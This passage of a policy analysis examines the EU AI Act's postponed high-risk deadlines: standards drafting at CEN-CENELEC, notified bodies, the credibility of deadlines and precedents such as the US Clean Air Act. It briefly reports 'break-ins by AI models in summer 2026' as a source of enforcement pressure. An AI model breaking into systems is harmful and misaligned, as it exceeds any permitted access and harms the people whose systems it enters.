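No published study isolates the effect of the postponement on what laboratories spend on safety, evaluation or compliance. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated compliance costs as a share of the total investment in a model, but it used a draft of the law and appeared almost two years before the Commission proposed the delay. Tao and colleagues mention that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, but that decision does not show whether Meta spent more or less on making the model safe.

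A simple comparison of spending before and after the delay would also mislead. The AI Omnibus entered into force within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face and six days before the AI Office gained its powers. If laboratories raised their safety budgets that autumn, the break-in, the threat of fines and the models' growing abilities would all be more plausible causes than the new date for high-risk systems. Researchers could separate these causes only if laboratories disclosed what they spent on each purpose over several years.

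### A fixed date or a conditional one

Because the dates are fixed, a company can work out how long it makes sense to wait. A provider of an Annex III system that needs 12 months for the work, the minimum DIGITALEUROPE gives for adopting a new standard, had to start by 2 December 2026 to be ready in time. Waiting longer makes rushing more expensive and leaves less time to learn anything useful.

The Commission's abandoned trigger, which tied the start to the availability of standards and guidance, could have made waiting more expensive than starting at once. If the Commission had announced on 1 October 2026 that enough support was available, the Annex III rules would have applied six months later, on 1 April 2027. In the credit-scoring example, if the new standards had cut the cost of the work by a quarter, to €22,500, but doing it in six months had added 50 per cent, waiting would have cost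 €33,750. That is about €32,100 in August 2026 money, compared with €30,000 for starting at once. Under the fixed date, with the same saving from standards and a milder rush, waiting costs €25,400, which is less than starting at once.

With such short notice, the trigger might therefore have pushed some companies to prepare earlier than the fixed date does, but it would also have penalised those that guessed wrong. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned two days after the proposal that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex. Unlike DIGITALEUROPE, the German AI association KIBV (2026) welcomed the conditional start.

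Even with fixed dates, companies do not know whether the standards will be ready by the deadline, and Deloitte's *The AI Omnibus* notes that it is unclear what happens if they are not. Early access to near-final drafts, which EAIF requested, would reduce that uncertainty. A company that could read a draft in early 2027 could start work on the parts unlikely to change, such as logging and data checks, and wait for the final text before working on the disputed thresholds.

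## What does postponement do to standards bodies and certifiers?

The legislators postponed the high-risk rules largely because the standards and the notified bodies were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had finished one of about 11 planned standards, and there is no clear sign that the extra time has changed their pace. Certifiers must hire staff before they can offer their service, and the postponement delays the income from it.

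### From request to Official Journal

A harmonised standard begins when the Commission sends standards organisations a formal request that names the subjects and sets a deadline. The organisations may refuse, but CEN and CENELEC accepted the request for AI standards. The current version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects: risk management, data sets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

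JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. Its experts come from more than 20 countries and join through their national standards bodies. When a draft is mature, the national bodies open it to comments from anyone interested, in a stage called the public enquiry. The experts work through the comments, and the national members of CEN and CENELEC then hold a formal vote.

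The European Commission reviews the finished standard. It told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it checks, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. The standard carries the presumption of conformity only after this citation. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption means authorities must prove that a system does not comply. Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

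Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems early, but do not write any of the text.

### Two missed deadlines and one standard

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. In April 2025, the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates for JTC 21, predicted that there would be delays and that drafts would go out for public comment over the summer.

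On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request and set a new deadline of 31 August, ten weeks away. It also asked for progress reports every three months, although the final report was due in less than three months. No draft had yet reached public enquiry, so CEN and CENELEC could not have met the new deadline. The committee's secretariat may have been working to a different deadline. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), the secretariat's slides for national governments that September, gives the new deadline as August 2026 and forecasts the first standards for the second half of that year.

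That forecast was right for the first standard. EN 18286, on quality management systems, went to public enquiry in autumn 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament's research service gives October as the month of publication, but that is when the Commission cited the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already announced publication on 30 July.

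Without the postponement, the Annex III rules would have started on 2 August 2026 with no cited standard at all.

The table shows the other drafts. It combines a July 2026 status report from Danish Standards, which runs the committee's secretariat (*Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, 2026), with a list from the same month on Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité (*AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). On 21 October, Parliament's research service still described everything except EN 18286 as under development.

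| Subject | Number ("prEN" marks a draft) | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry until 20 August 2026 |
| Types of computer vision task | prEN 18288 | Public enquiry until 16 July 2026 |
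| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Enquiry finished, comments under review before a vote |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission, enquiry planned for September 2026 |
| Data sets | prEN 18284 | With the Commission, enquiry planned for September 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

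The one finished standard, EN 18286, only partly helps the recruitment software company, which can use it to organise its testing, record-keeping and incident procedures. The standard on bias, the most relevant to a program that ranks applicants over 50 too low, was not yet open for public comment in July. The only draft that covers accuracy is for systems that interpret images, and none of the major projects on the Luxembourg list has robustness in its title.

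EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If the drafts on bias and data sets entered enquiry in September 2026 and move at the same speed, the Commission will cite them around September 2027, about three months before the Annex III rules begin. Companies have 13 and a half months between the citation of EN 18286 and the start of the rules, but they will have less than the 12 months DIGITALEUROPE asked for with any standard cited after 2 December 2026.

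### Why the work was late

The committee began work before it knew what the AI Act would require. The Commission issued its first request a year before legislators adopted the Act, and later had to revise the request to match the final text.

The experts also had little existing work to build on. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for quality management, but decided that its concept of risk was fundamentally different from the Act's. The standard and the Act also have different aims, so JTC 21 had to write its own. The secretariat told governments that the new standards were the first of their kind and highly complex.

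In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. These were problems with the basic design of the set, so editing alone could not correct them.

The committee's size slowed it further. Many of its experts were new to writing standards, and the secretariat considers consensus among so many groups essential to quality but slow to reach. When two drafts went to an internal ballot in June 2025, members sent in many comments, which the experts then had to settle in meetings, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. Trade unions were among the commenters.

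These explanations all come from the Commission and the standards bodies, which share responsibility for the delay and so have little reason to mention poor planning. The explanations are plausible, and the February review supports them. But the Commission allowed 23 months for the work, and the first and most advanced standard took 38.

### The faster procedure of October 2025

In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. CEN and CENELEC would also skip the formal vote on a draft if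 its public enquiry went well.

Skipping the vote means that the experts will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, which they are to start preparing immediately after publication. A company might therefore build its procedures on a text that the committee is already revising. The Commission could also refuse to cite the standard because of a fault that a commenter had pointed out months earlier.

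The national members approved the first standard, EN 18286, in a formal vote instead of taking the short cut of skipping it. The other standards seem unable to meet the target. Drafts that were due to enter public enquiry in September can hardly be ready by the end of December, even without a formal vote.

The Commission's request for standards expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it if drafts are still unfinished then. In the AI Omnibus, legislators added to the workload by telling the Commission to request further standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product safety law together.

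### Who gains from a late standard?

Companies help write the standards that will apply to them, so how the law links those standards to the start date affects how companies behave on standards committees.

Under the Commission's abandoned trigger, slow work in a standards committee could have delayed companies' obligations. At CEPS's estimate of €29,277 a year per system, a company with 20 high-risk systems would have saved about €49,000 for each month it delayed the standards. The delay could have lasted at most about ten months, the span between the trigger's earliest and latest possible dates. The company could therefore have saved up to €490,000, while raising one more objection in a working group costs very little.

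The trigger would also have given consumer groups that wanted early protection a reason to accept a weak standard quickly.

With a fixed date, a company that must comply in December 2027 loses by delaying, because it will have to interpret the law without help. Consumer groups and trade unions can hold out for stricter wording without postponing anyone's protection, and their bargaining position improves as the date approaches. This is a good argument for the legislators' choice, but some participants can still benefit from delay:

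- A large company with its own lawyers and test laboratories can manage without a standard better than a small competitor can.
- A company whose products will all be exempt as existing systems has little interest in when the standards appear.
- Anyone who expects legislators to respond to missing standards with another postponement has the same motive as under the trigger.

The last of these is the most serious, because legislators have already done it once.

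There is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately slowed the work. The timing also counts against the trigger as a cause of the delay. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed the trigger in November 2025, even though the Act still had a fixed date of August 2026.

It is harder to tell whether the postponement has slowed the drafting. In December 2025, ETUC wrote in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that it did not expect the AI Omnibus to affect the work significantly, and Danish Standards wrote in July that the work was continuing at a fast pace. Both organisations are close to the committee. Since then, the first standard has arrived when the secretariat had forecast, but others have slipped. In late 2025, CEN-CENELEC wrote in *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* that it expected the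 risk management draft to reach public enquiry soon, but the enquiry was still open at the end of July 2026. This delay could come from the same technical problems that held up the drafts before the postponement.

### Who sits on the committee?

The incentives matter more if the companies that would gain from delay dominate the committee, and the two available counts differ on whether they do. A questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025 found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. *Big Tech's Influence on EU AI Standards Raises Concerns* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory examined a sample of members and found 23 from academia (16 per cent) and 13 from civil society (9 per cent).

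Part of the difference may come from how experts were categorised. The questionnaire also had categories for public authorities and independents, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The Observatory complained that consultants do not have to name the clients they represent. Outsiders cannot check experts' affiliations, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish them and their code of conduct limits what members may reveal about one another. The Commission told the Ombudsman that even its own officials can see only which national body appointed an expert.

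The Commission defended a strong industry presence, arguing that companies will be the main users of the standards and have the technical knowledge the work needs. It rejected the Observatory's proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, since these would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

The number of members does not measure influence. The national standards bodies cast the formal votes. The four EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment have no vote but can still shape the texts. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286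 from the beginning. The environmental organisation mostly follows the work from a distance.

A long process is hardest on the participants with the least money. The Commission's evaluation of the standards system lists the length of the process and the cost of taking part among the main obstacles for these four organisations. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, not just AI. A large technology company can much more easily keep an expert on the committee for another two years. Delay can therefore shift influence towards industry, even if nobody deliberately obstructs the process.

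The European Ombudsman examined the Commission's supervision of the process after a complaint from the Observatory. In a letter of 13 May 2026, the Ombudsman praised the Commission's detailed reply but considered that important issues remained. The inquiry closed on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman (2026)). That finding does not settle which count of the membership is right.

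### Standards written by the Commission

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications in place of standards when the standards organisations refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver inadequate texts. The Commission may do this only if no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. A company may use a method other than the common specifications only if it can show that the method is at least equivalent.

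CEN and CENELEC have been past their deadline since 31 August 2025, so the Commission need only conclude that citation is not coming soon enough before it can adopt common specifications. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any and might fill the gaps with guidance instead, which carries no presumption of conformity. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

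The Commission is reluctant to write its own text because it values the technical knowledge and agreement that the committee brings together, and it would need many of the same experts. If it announced its own text, some of them might also stop working on the standards.

But a credible threat by the Commission to write the text itself could speed up the committee. Companies generally prefer a text they help to write to one that officials write for them, so they would have a reason to settle their differences first. The Commission gave up much of that pressure by stating that it had no such plans. It could recover some by naming a date in early 2027 after which it would start drafting for any subject without a finished standard. Starting in the autumn would probably be too late for December.

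### Who needs a notified body?

Because most Annex III providers assess their own systems, certifiers depend on biometrics and the products covered by Annex I.

Even in biometrics, private certifiers will get only part of the work. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a system, Article 43 gives the notified body's role to the market surveillance authority. Other biometric providers, and manufacturers whose product law allows it, can avoid an outside check by applying the AI standards or common specifications in full. For manufacturers, these must cover "all requirements" in Section 2, so they need a notified body if even one standard is missing.

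Demand for certification depends on how quickly the standards committee finishes its work. Many biometric companies will need no certifier if every standard is ready by late 2027, but they will all need one at once if any is missing. Late standards bring certifiers more business, though certifiers must then judge systems without agreed criteria.

A certifier must go through several steps before it can accept customers. It applies to a national authority, which checks its independence and competence and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They then have two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited, or two months if it is not. The application must specify what the certifier will assess, using a new EU list of codes. The list covers 11 product laws, three kinds of biometric system and eight types of technology, with a separate code for generative AI. A laboratory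 that specialises in lifts must therefore also show that it understands the type of AI inside them.

There is no widely reported count of the bodies designated so far, but the number was probably small in spring 2026. *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* (2026), an article by the certification company DQS, reports that in March only eight of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that have to designate these bodies, and at least 12 had missed the August 2025 deadline entirely.

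### The 18-month transition

Existing certifiers may assess AI for 18 months without a new designation, which eases the shortage of certifiers for regulated products. This applies only to organisations that certify under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices, and whose independence and competence were checked as part of their designation. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

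Under Recital 18, the power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in late January 2028, about six months before the rules for these products start on 2 August 2028. If the power does end then, a body still waiting for its designation would have to stop just as manufacturers were preparing for the new rules. Article 43 sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. If Article 43 prevails over the recital, as it should, a body that applied in time could continue while the authority decides.

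Biometrics has no such arrangement, because Section A covers only products. Biometric certifiers need a full designation before they can assess any system, and their customers' duties start eight months earlier than those for products. If the EU runs short of certifiers, biometric companies are likely to be affected first.

### When should a certifier hire?

A certifier has to pay for specialists before it earns anything from them. Suppose one hired four AI assessors in time for August 2026, at a total cost of €400,000 a year. The postponement would leave it spending about €533,000 on them over another 16 months, while few customers needed a certificate. The CEPS study implies that audits and outside review cost a company about €68,000 to €105,000 when it sets up its quality management system and certifies one product. The certifier would need five to eight such customers to recover the €533,000.

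A certifier that hired staff for a deadline that was then postponed will be tempted to hire late next time. So will its competitors, and their customers have their own reasons to wait. If everyone starts in mid-2027, the applications will arrive together while some certifiers are still seeking designation. Something similar happened with medical devices, where legislators extended the deadline in 2023 because notified bodies could not keep up.

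The fixed dates make this problem smaller than the trigger would have, because a certifier can now plan back from December 2027 or August 2028. Six months' notice under the trigger would hardly have been enough time to recruit and train assessors and then obtain a designation.

Applying also takes less paperwork now. An organisation that certifies under several product laws needs only one application for the AI Act and can reuse documents from its earlier designations. Where a product law provides for it, a new certifier can apply under that law and the AI Act at the same time.

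Uncertainty about the law gives certifiers a reason to delay hiring, particularly in medicine. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide where it will limit the AI Act's duties for regulated products. In March 2026, DQS described a separate proposal from the Commission's health department to take AI medical devices out of the high-risk rules unless the Commission later brought them back. A certifier that specialises in these devices could hire a team for work that then disappears.

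The AI Office may bring some certifiers extra work. It is responsible for the outside assessment of certain systems it supervises, including biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It must delegate these assessments to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly.

DQS advises companies to ask notified bodies now about their designation plans and capacity. The advice suits DQS's own business, but early enquiries also help certifiers decide when to hire. A certifier that has signed five biometric companies for 2027 can justify hiring a team, while one with only forecasts of demand may wait for the standards.

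## Do postponed deadlines remain credible?

Companies, certifiers and standards committees have to guess whether the EU will keep the new dates for the AI Act's high-risk rules, December 2027 and August 2028. Those who expect another delay will prepare less, and poor preparation makes another delay more likely. Legislators have postponed other deadlines in this way, and the rules that eventually applied were often weaker than the originals. In autumn 2026, nobody appears to have formally proposed moving the high-risk dates again, but some causes of the first postponement remain.

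### Why a sensible deadline is hard to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan a government can announce today may no longer be its best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this underlying problem time inconsistency.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government wants nobody to live. The government announces that it will not build dams or levees there. But if people build houses anyway, it will prefer protecting the houses to letting them flood. People who foresee this go ahead and build.

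Kydland and Prescott also put the problem in a two-period model. The government chooses a policy π₁ now and π₂ later, companies choose x₁ now and x₂ later, and S measures how well society does. Companies look ahead, so x₁ depends on the π₂ they expect. By the second period x₁ is in the past, and the government picks the π₂ for which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

where X₁ and X₂ describe how companies respond in each period. A government that could fix the whole plan at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

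(∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

This term is the effect of the expected later policy on what companies do early. For a compliance deadline, x₁ is the work companies do beforehand and π₂ is how strictly the government enforces the rules on the day. The prospect of strict enforcement makes companies prepare. When the day arrives, enforcement can no longer influence that preparation, so the government weighs only the immediate advantages and disadvantages of enforcing.

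Repeated over several deadlines, the problem becomes a loop:

1. Legislators announce a date that leaves enough time for companies that start promptly.
2. Some companies doubt the date and put off the work.
3. Many companies are unready as the date approaches, so enforcement would mean fining them or taking useful products off the market.
4. Legislators decide that a delay costs less, and move the date.
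5. The companies that waited have saved money, so more of them wait next time.

Whether a deadline holds can depend on whether companies expect it to. Suppose each company prepares only if it thinks the chance that the deadline will hold is above some minimum, and these minimums are spread evenly between 20 and 80 per cent. Legislators enforce the rules only if at least half of the companies are ready. If companies think the deadline has a 70 per cent chance of holding, 83 per cent of them prepare and legislators enforce it. If they put the chance at 40 per cent, only a third prepare and legislators postpone. The law and the costs are the same in both cases, but the outcome changes when companies' estimate falls below 50 per cent.

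In the example, readiness depends only on companies. Under the AI Act it also depends on standards bodies and national governments, so a company that is certain the deadline will hold may still be unable to meet it.

### Car emissions under the 1970 Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same proportion by 1976. No carmaker was mass-producing technology that could do this, and carmakers could be fined up to $10,000 for each non-compliant car.

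The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant a one-year extension of the deadline. Its head, William Ruckelshaus, refused one in 1972, and the carmakers sued. In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to him. The judges recognised that the threat behind the deadline was not credible. They observed that the EPA could in theory shut down the car industry but would undoubtedly never do so, since about one in seven American jobs depended on cars.

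Ruckelshaus granted the extension that April. Congress moved the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits by another year in 1974, and the EPA did so again in 1975. In August 1977, when carmakers were about to start producing 1978 models that did not meet the limits, Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0 gram, starting in 1981. New cars did not have to meet the 0.4-gram limit until the mid-1990s, under a law passed in 1990.

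Cars nevertheless became much cleaner during the delays. Whenever the EPA granted an extension, the 1970 act required it to set interim limits as strict as available technology could meet. The interim limits for 1975 were looser than the original ones but strict enough that most new American cars came with catalytic converters. Honda had also shown in 1972 that its new engine could meet the original hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits without a converter, which made it harder for other companies to call those limits impossible.

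The carmakers' strategy of waiting therefore only partly succeeded. They got five or six more years to meet the limits on two pollutants and a weaker limit on the third, but they had to invest in new technology throughout.

### Deforestation and sustainability reporting

The EU Deforestation Regulation of 2023 bans the sale of products such as coffee, cocoa, soya and wood if they were grown on recently deforested land. Large and medium-sized companies were to start checking their supply chains on 30 December 2024. Legislators postponed the rules by a year in December 2024, after companies and trading partners complained that they were not ready. In 2025 the Commission warned that its IT system might not cope with the number of declarations, and legislators postponed the rules by another year, to 30 December 2026. Both amendments came within days of the deadline, as the AI Omnibus did.

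The first amendment changed little except the dates. Parliament tried to add a category of "no-risk" countries with lighter duties but dropped it in negotiations with the Council. A year later, legislators weakened the duties. Only the company that first puts a product on the market now has to file a full declaration. Small producers in low-risk countries file a simpler one, and books and newspapers are exempt. Legislators also told the Commission to look for further simplifications by April 2026. Some large food companies that had already prepared, including Nestlé, had asked the EU to keep the date.

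Sustainability reporting followed the same pattern in a single round of proposals. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to publish data on their environmental and social effects, starting with the largest listed companies for the 2024 financial year. In February 2025 the Commission proposed one directive that would delay the start for the next groups of companies by two years and another that would reduce the number of companies covered. Legislators adopted the first, known as the "stop-the-clock" directive, within two months.

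The second followed in February 2026 and limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The Commission had estimated that even its milder proposal would exempt about 80 per cent of the companies covered. A manufacturer with 600 employees that had prepared to report on 2025 therefore never had to do so.

| Rule and original start | Times postponed | What happened |
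|---|---|---|
| US limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, 1975 | Four | Original limits from 1980 and 1981 |
| US limit on nitrogen oxides, 1976 | Three | Limit 2.5 times as high from 1981, original level from the 1990s |
| EU deforestation rules, December 2024 | Two by the end of 2025 | Lighter duties |
| EU sustainability reporting, second group, 2025 | Once | Most companies exempt |
| Colorado's AI law, February 2026 | Once | Repealed before it started |

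These cases cannot show how often a delay leads to weaker rules, because a deadline that legislators move once and then keep attracts less attention. For example, the EU's 2023 extension for older medical devices did not change the requirements themselves. Legislators are also more likely to both delay and weaken an unpopular rule, so the delay may not have caused the weakening.

The difference between the outcomes still fits the theory. American carmakers had to meet interim limits while they waited, and they developed the technology that the final limits required. The second group of companies under the reporting directive had no interim duty, and the Commission had announced the cuts along with the delay, so they had strong reason to stop work. The AI Act also has no interim version of its high-risk requirements, but legislators kept most of those requirements when they moved the dates.

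### Reasons to believe the new dates

Legislators chose calendar dates over the Commission's conditional start, so everyone can see whether they keep to them. Under the conditional start, the Commission could have presented a late start as a technical judgement. Recital 40 of the AI Omnibus also gives avoiding "further delays" as a reason for the Commission to have support measures ready in time. The recital is not binding, but anyone who proposes another delay will have to explain why the Commission did not have those measures ready.

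EU institutions are also still preparing for the December 2027 deadline. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some private deployers must carry out before using certain Annex III systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that comments are open until 15 January 2027 and that the duty starts on 2 December 2027. Officials would have little reason to finish this work now if they expected to move the date.

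The AI Omnibus also gives the AI Office strong powers over the systems it supervises, in Articles 75a to 75d:

- It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires it, a judge must approve the inspection first.
- It can make a company's promises legally binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them.
- It can charge a company for every day it disobeys, up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is about €274,000 a day.
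- It must publish its decisions on binding promises and breaches, including any penalties, and can recover the costs of enforcement from companies that break the rules.

The regulator has five years to act after a breach ends. A company that ignores the high-risk rules in December 2027 because nobody seems to be checking could still be fined years later, which makes relying on weak early enforcement riskier.

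The AI Office's powers are better evidence that the EU will enforce rules that already apply than that it will keep the high-risk dates. If legislators postponed those dates again, the AI Office would have no high-risk requirements to enforce in the meantime. It also supervises only some high-risk systems, and national authorities supervise the rest.

The AI Office also needs staff to use these powers. Legislators promised it adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the promise depends on future budgets. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September report in The New York Times that the Office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people.

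### Reasons to doubt them

Most EU member states have themselves missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves certifiers. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before that date. As of 17 June 2026, nine had designated both authorities, 12 had made partial progress and six had designated none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

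*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a very different picture, reporting that governments complied and that the EU's first list contains about 2,000 authorities. That list apparently includes existing regulators of banks, insurers and other sectors, so a country can have many bodies on it and still lack a working authority for recruitment software. The figures therefore do not necessarily conflict, but a long list is weak evidence that anyone is ready to enforce the Act.

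The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page says the Commission may open an infringement procedure, the first step towards taking a country to court, against governments that miss the deadline. Despite this threat, six countries still had no authority more than ten months after the deadline.

Laura Caroli, the former AI Act negotiator, considers the delays in setting up national authorities a bigger obstacle than the late standards. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, she points out that standards are voluntary, whereas the Act cannot work without national enforcement. Governments also vote on the Act's dates in the Council, so they can help create the conditions for a postponement by setting up their authorities late, then vote for it because the authorities are missing. The campaign group epicenter.works warns of a "vicious cycle of delays" and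 of national authorities without the resources to do their job.

The Commission is also behind. In July 2026, *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reported that the EU register of high-risk systems would not be ready until the second half of 2027. That could leave only a few months, or even weeks, before providers of Annex III systems need it. An official IT system also contributed to the second postponement of the deforestation rules.

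Like EDRi, AlgorithmWatch worries about the precedent, because powerful actors can now treat implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike".

### When would a second delay have to start?

After the break-ins by AI models in summer 2026, much of the political pressure that autumn was for stronger enforcement. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. Other members proposed adding rules on liability for harm caused by AI. In November, three organisations, two members of Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use all their powers over developers of the most advanced models, including fines and removal from the market.

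These demands concern general-purpose models, however, and barely cover recruitment or credit software. Pressure to ease the burden on industry also continues. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy professor Philip Haynes, describes the AI Omnibus as a shift in EU priorities towards removing barriers for business. He notes that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has argued that too much regulation holds back industrial uses of AI.

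The next obvious opportunity to reopen the Act is the "digital fitness check", a review of the combined effect of all the EU's digital laws. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* gives its expected date as the first quarter of 2027. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls it the second step of the simplification programme that began with the omnibus proposals.

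The AI Omnibus took just over eight months. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose another delay for Annex III systems by late March 2027 for it to take effect before 2 December. The fitness check is a review, and a proposal based on it would probably come later, so it is unlikely to move the Annex III date in time. It is more likely to move the August 2028 date for regulated products, because the Commission could wait until late November 2027 to propose a change. Legislators could act faster with a short amendment that changes only the dates, as they did for sustainability reporting.

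### Did the EU only buy time?

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act's main problems are in its design and that new dates cannot fix them. She writes that the AI Omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". The standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, and she thinks a standard that suits one may be almost meaningless in another. Some products need certifiers qualified under several laws at once, and few such certifiers exist. It also remains unclear how national authorities and the AI Office will work together.

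She also thinks the delay has a downside. Companies remain uncertain for longer, which favours those with enough lawyers and money to cope. She praises the new ban on AI systems that create intimate images without consent, because legislators identified a specific problem and fixed it. She thinks they should have done the same with the rest of the Act.

Her criticism is strongest on the standards, since a late standard that is also too general would leave companies little better off in 2027. It is weaker on certification, because the AI Omnibus did change the procedure, and she concedes that the change could simplify matters considerably if there are enough qualified certifiers. One of her examples, the computing threshold for the largest general-purpose models, is irrelevant to the delay because legislators did not postpone those rules.

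The opposing view is that enforcing unworkable rules would have damaged the Act more than postponing them. The Commission came close to this argument in its proposal, warning that missing authorities, certifiers and standards could "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of key provisions. If the rules had started in August 2026, without standards or enough working authorities, companies that ignored them would probably have escaped punishment, and others would have learned that the EU does not enforce its AI law. The American court made a similar point in 1973 when it noted that nobody would really shut down the car industry.

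This argument justifies a delay only for duties that were unworkable. Legislators could have let others, such as keeping logs, take effect on time without risking the Act's credibility.

Raposo and the defenders of the delay both think that rules nobody can follow do little good, but they disagree about whether the EU is using the extra time to make the rules workable. The evidence so far is mixed. One standard has been cited and a draft impact assessment template has been published, but many national authorities were still unreported or incomplete at the last count. The Good Lobby (2026) suggests that the AI Omnibus may even have made the rules more complicated.

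Raposo's own solution also has a drawback. Legislators can change the Act's design only by reopening it, which would give companies another reason to wait for the final rules. A second delay for the same reasons would be harder to defend than the first, because governments and the Commission would have had 16 more months to deal with causes they largely control.

### How to make a deadline harder to move

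Fixed dates are the simplest remedy, and the EU already has them, but legislators can replace one fixed date with another. Kydland and Prescott suggested slowing down changes to economic rules, for example by letting new rules take effect only two years after legislators adopt them. An equivalent rule for deadlines might forbid any postponement in the 12 months before a deadline. Companies could then stop waiting for a postponement and start work. But such a rule would have forced the EU to start the Annex III duties in August 2026 without any standards, and EU legislators could repeal it in the same act that moved the date.

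Automatic fallbacks make a deadline easier to keep. The law could specify in advance what replaces a missing standard, such as specifications written by the Commission or a short list of basic tests. The interim limits in the Clean Air Act worked this way. In the earlier example, legislators enforced the rules only if half of the companies were ready. If a fallback let them enforce the rules with only a third ready, the tipping point would fall from a 50 per cent belief in the deadline to 40 per cent, and a deadline that companies half doubted could survive. The AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications but does not require it to, and someone would have to draft them long before the deadline. An easy fallback could also tempt companies on the standards committees to prefer it to a demanding standard.

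Legislators can also start some duties on time and delay only those that are not ready. The Cyber Resilience Act does this with its early reporting duty, and the first group of companies under the reporting directive kept publishing while the others waited. A partial start gives authorities practice and makes inaction risky for companies. It can fail if the law is unclear about which duties have begun, as with monitoring and incident reporting under the AI Act. It may also become permanent if legislators decide that the early duties are enough.

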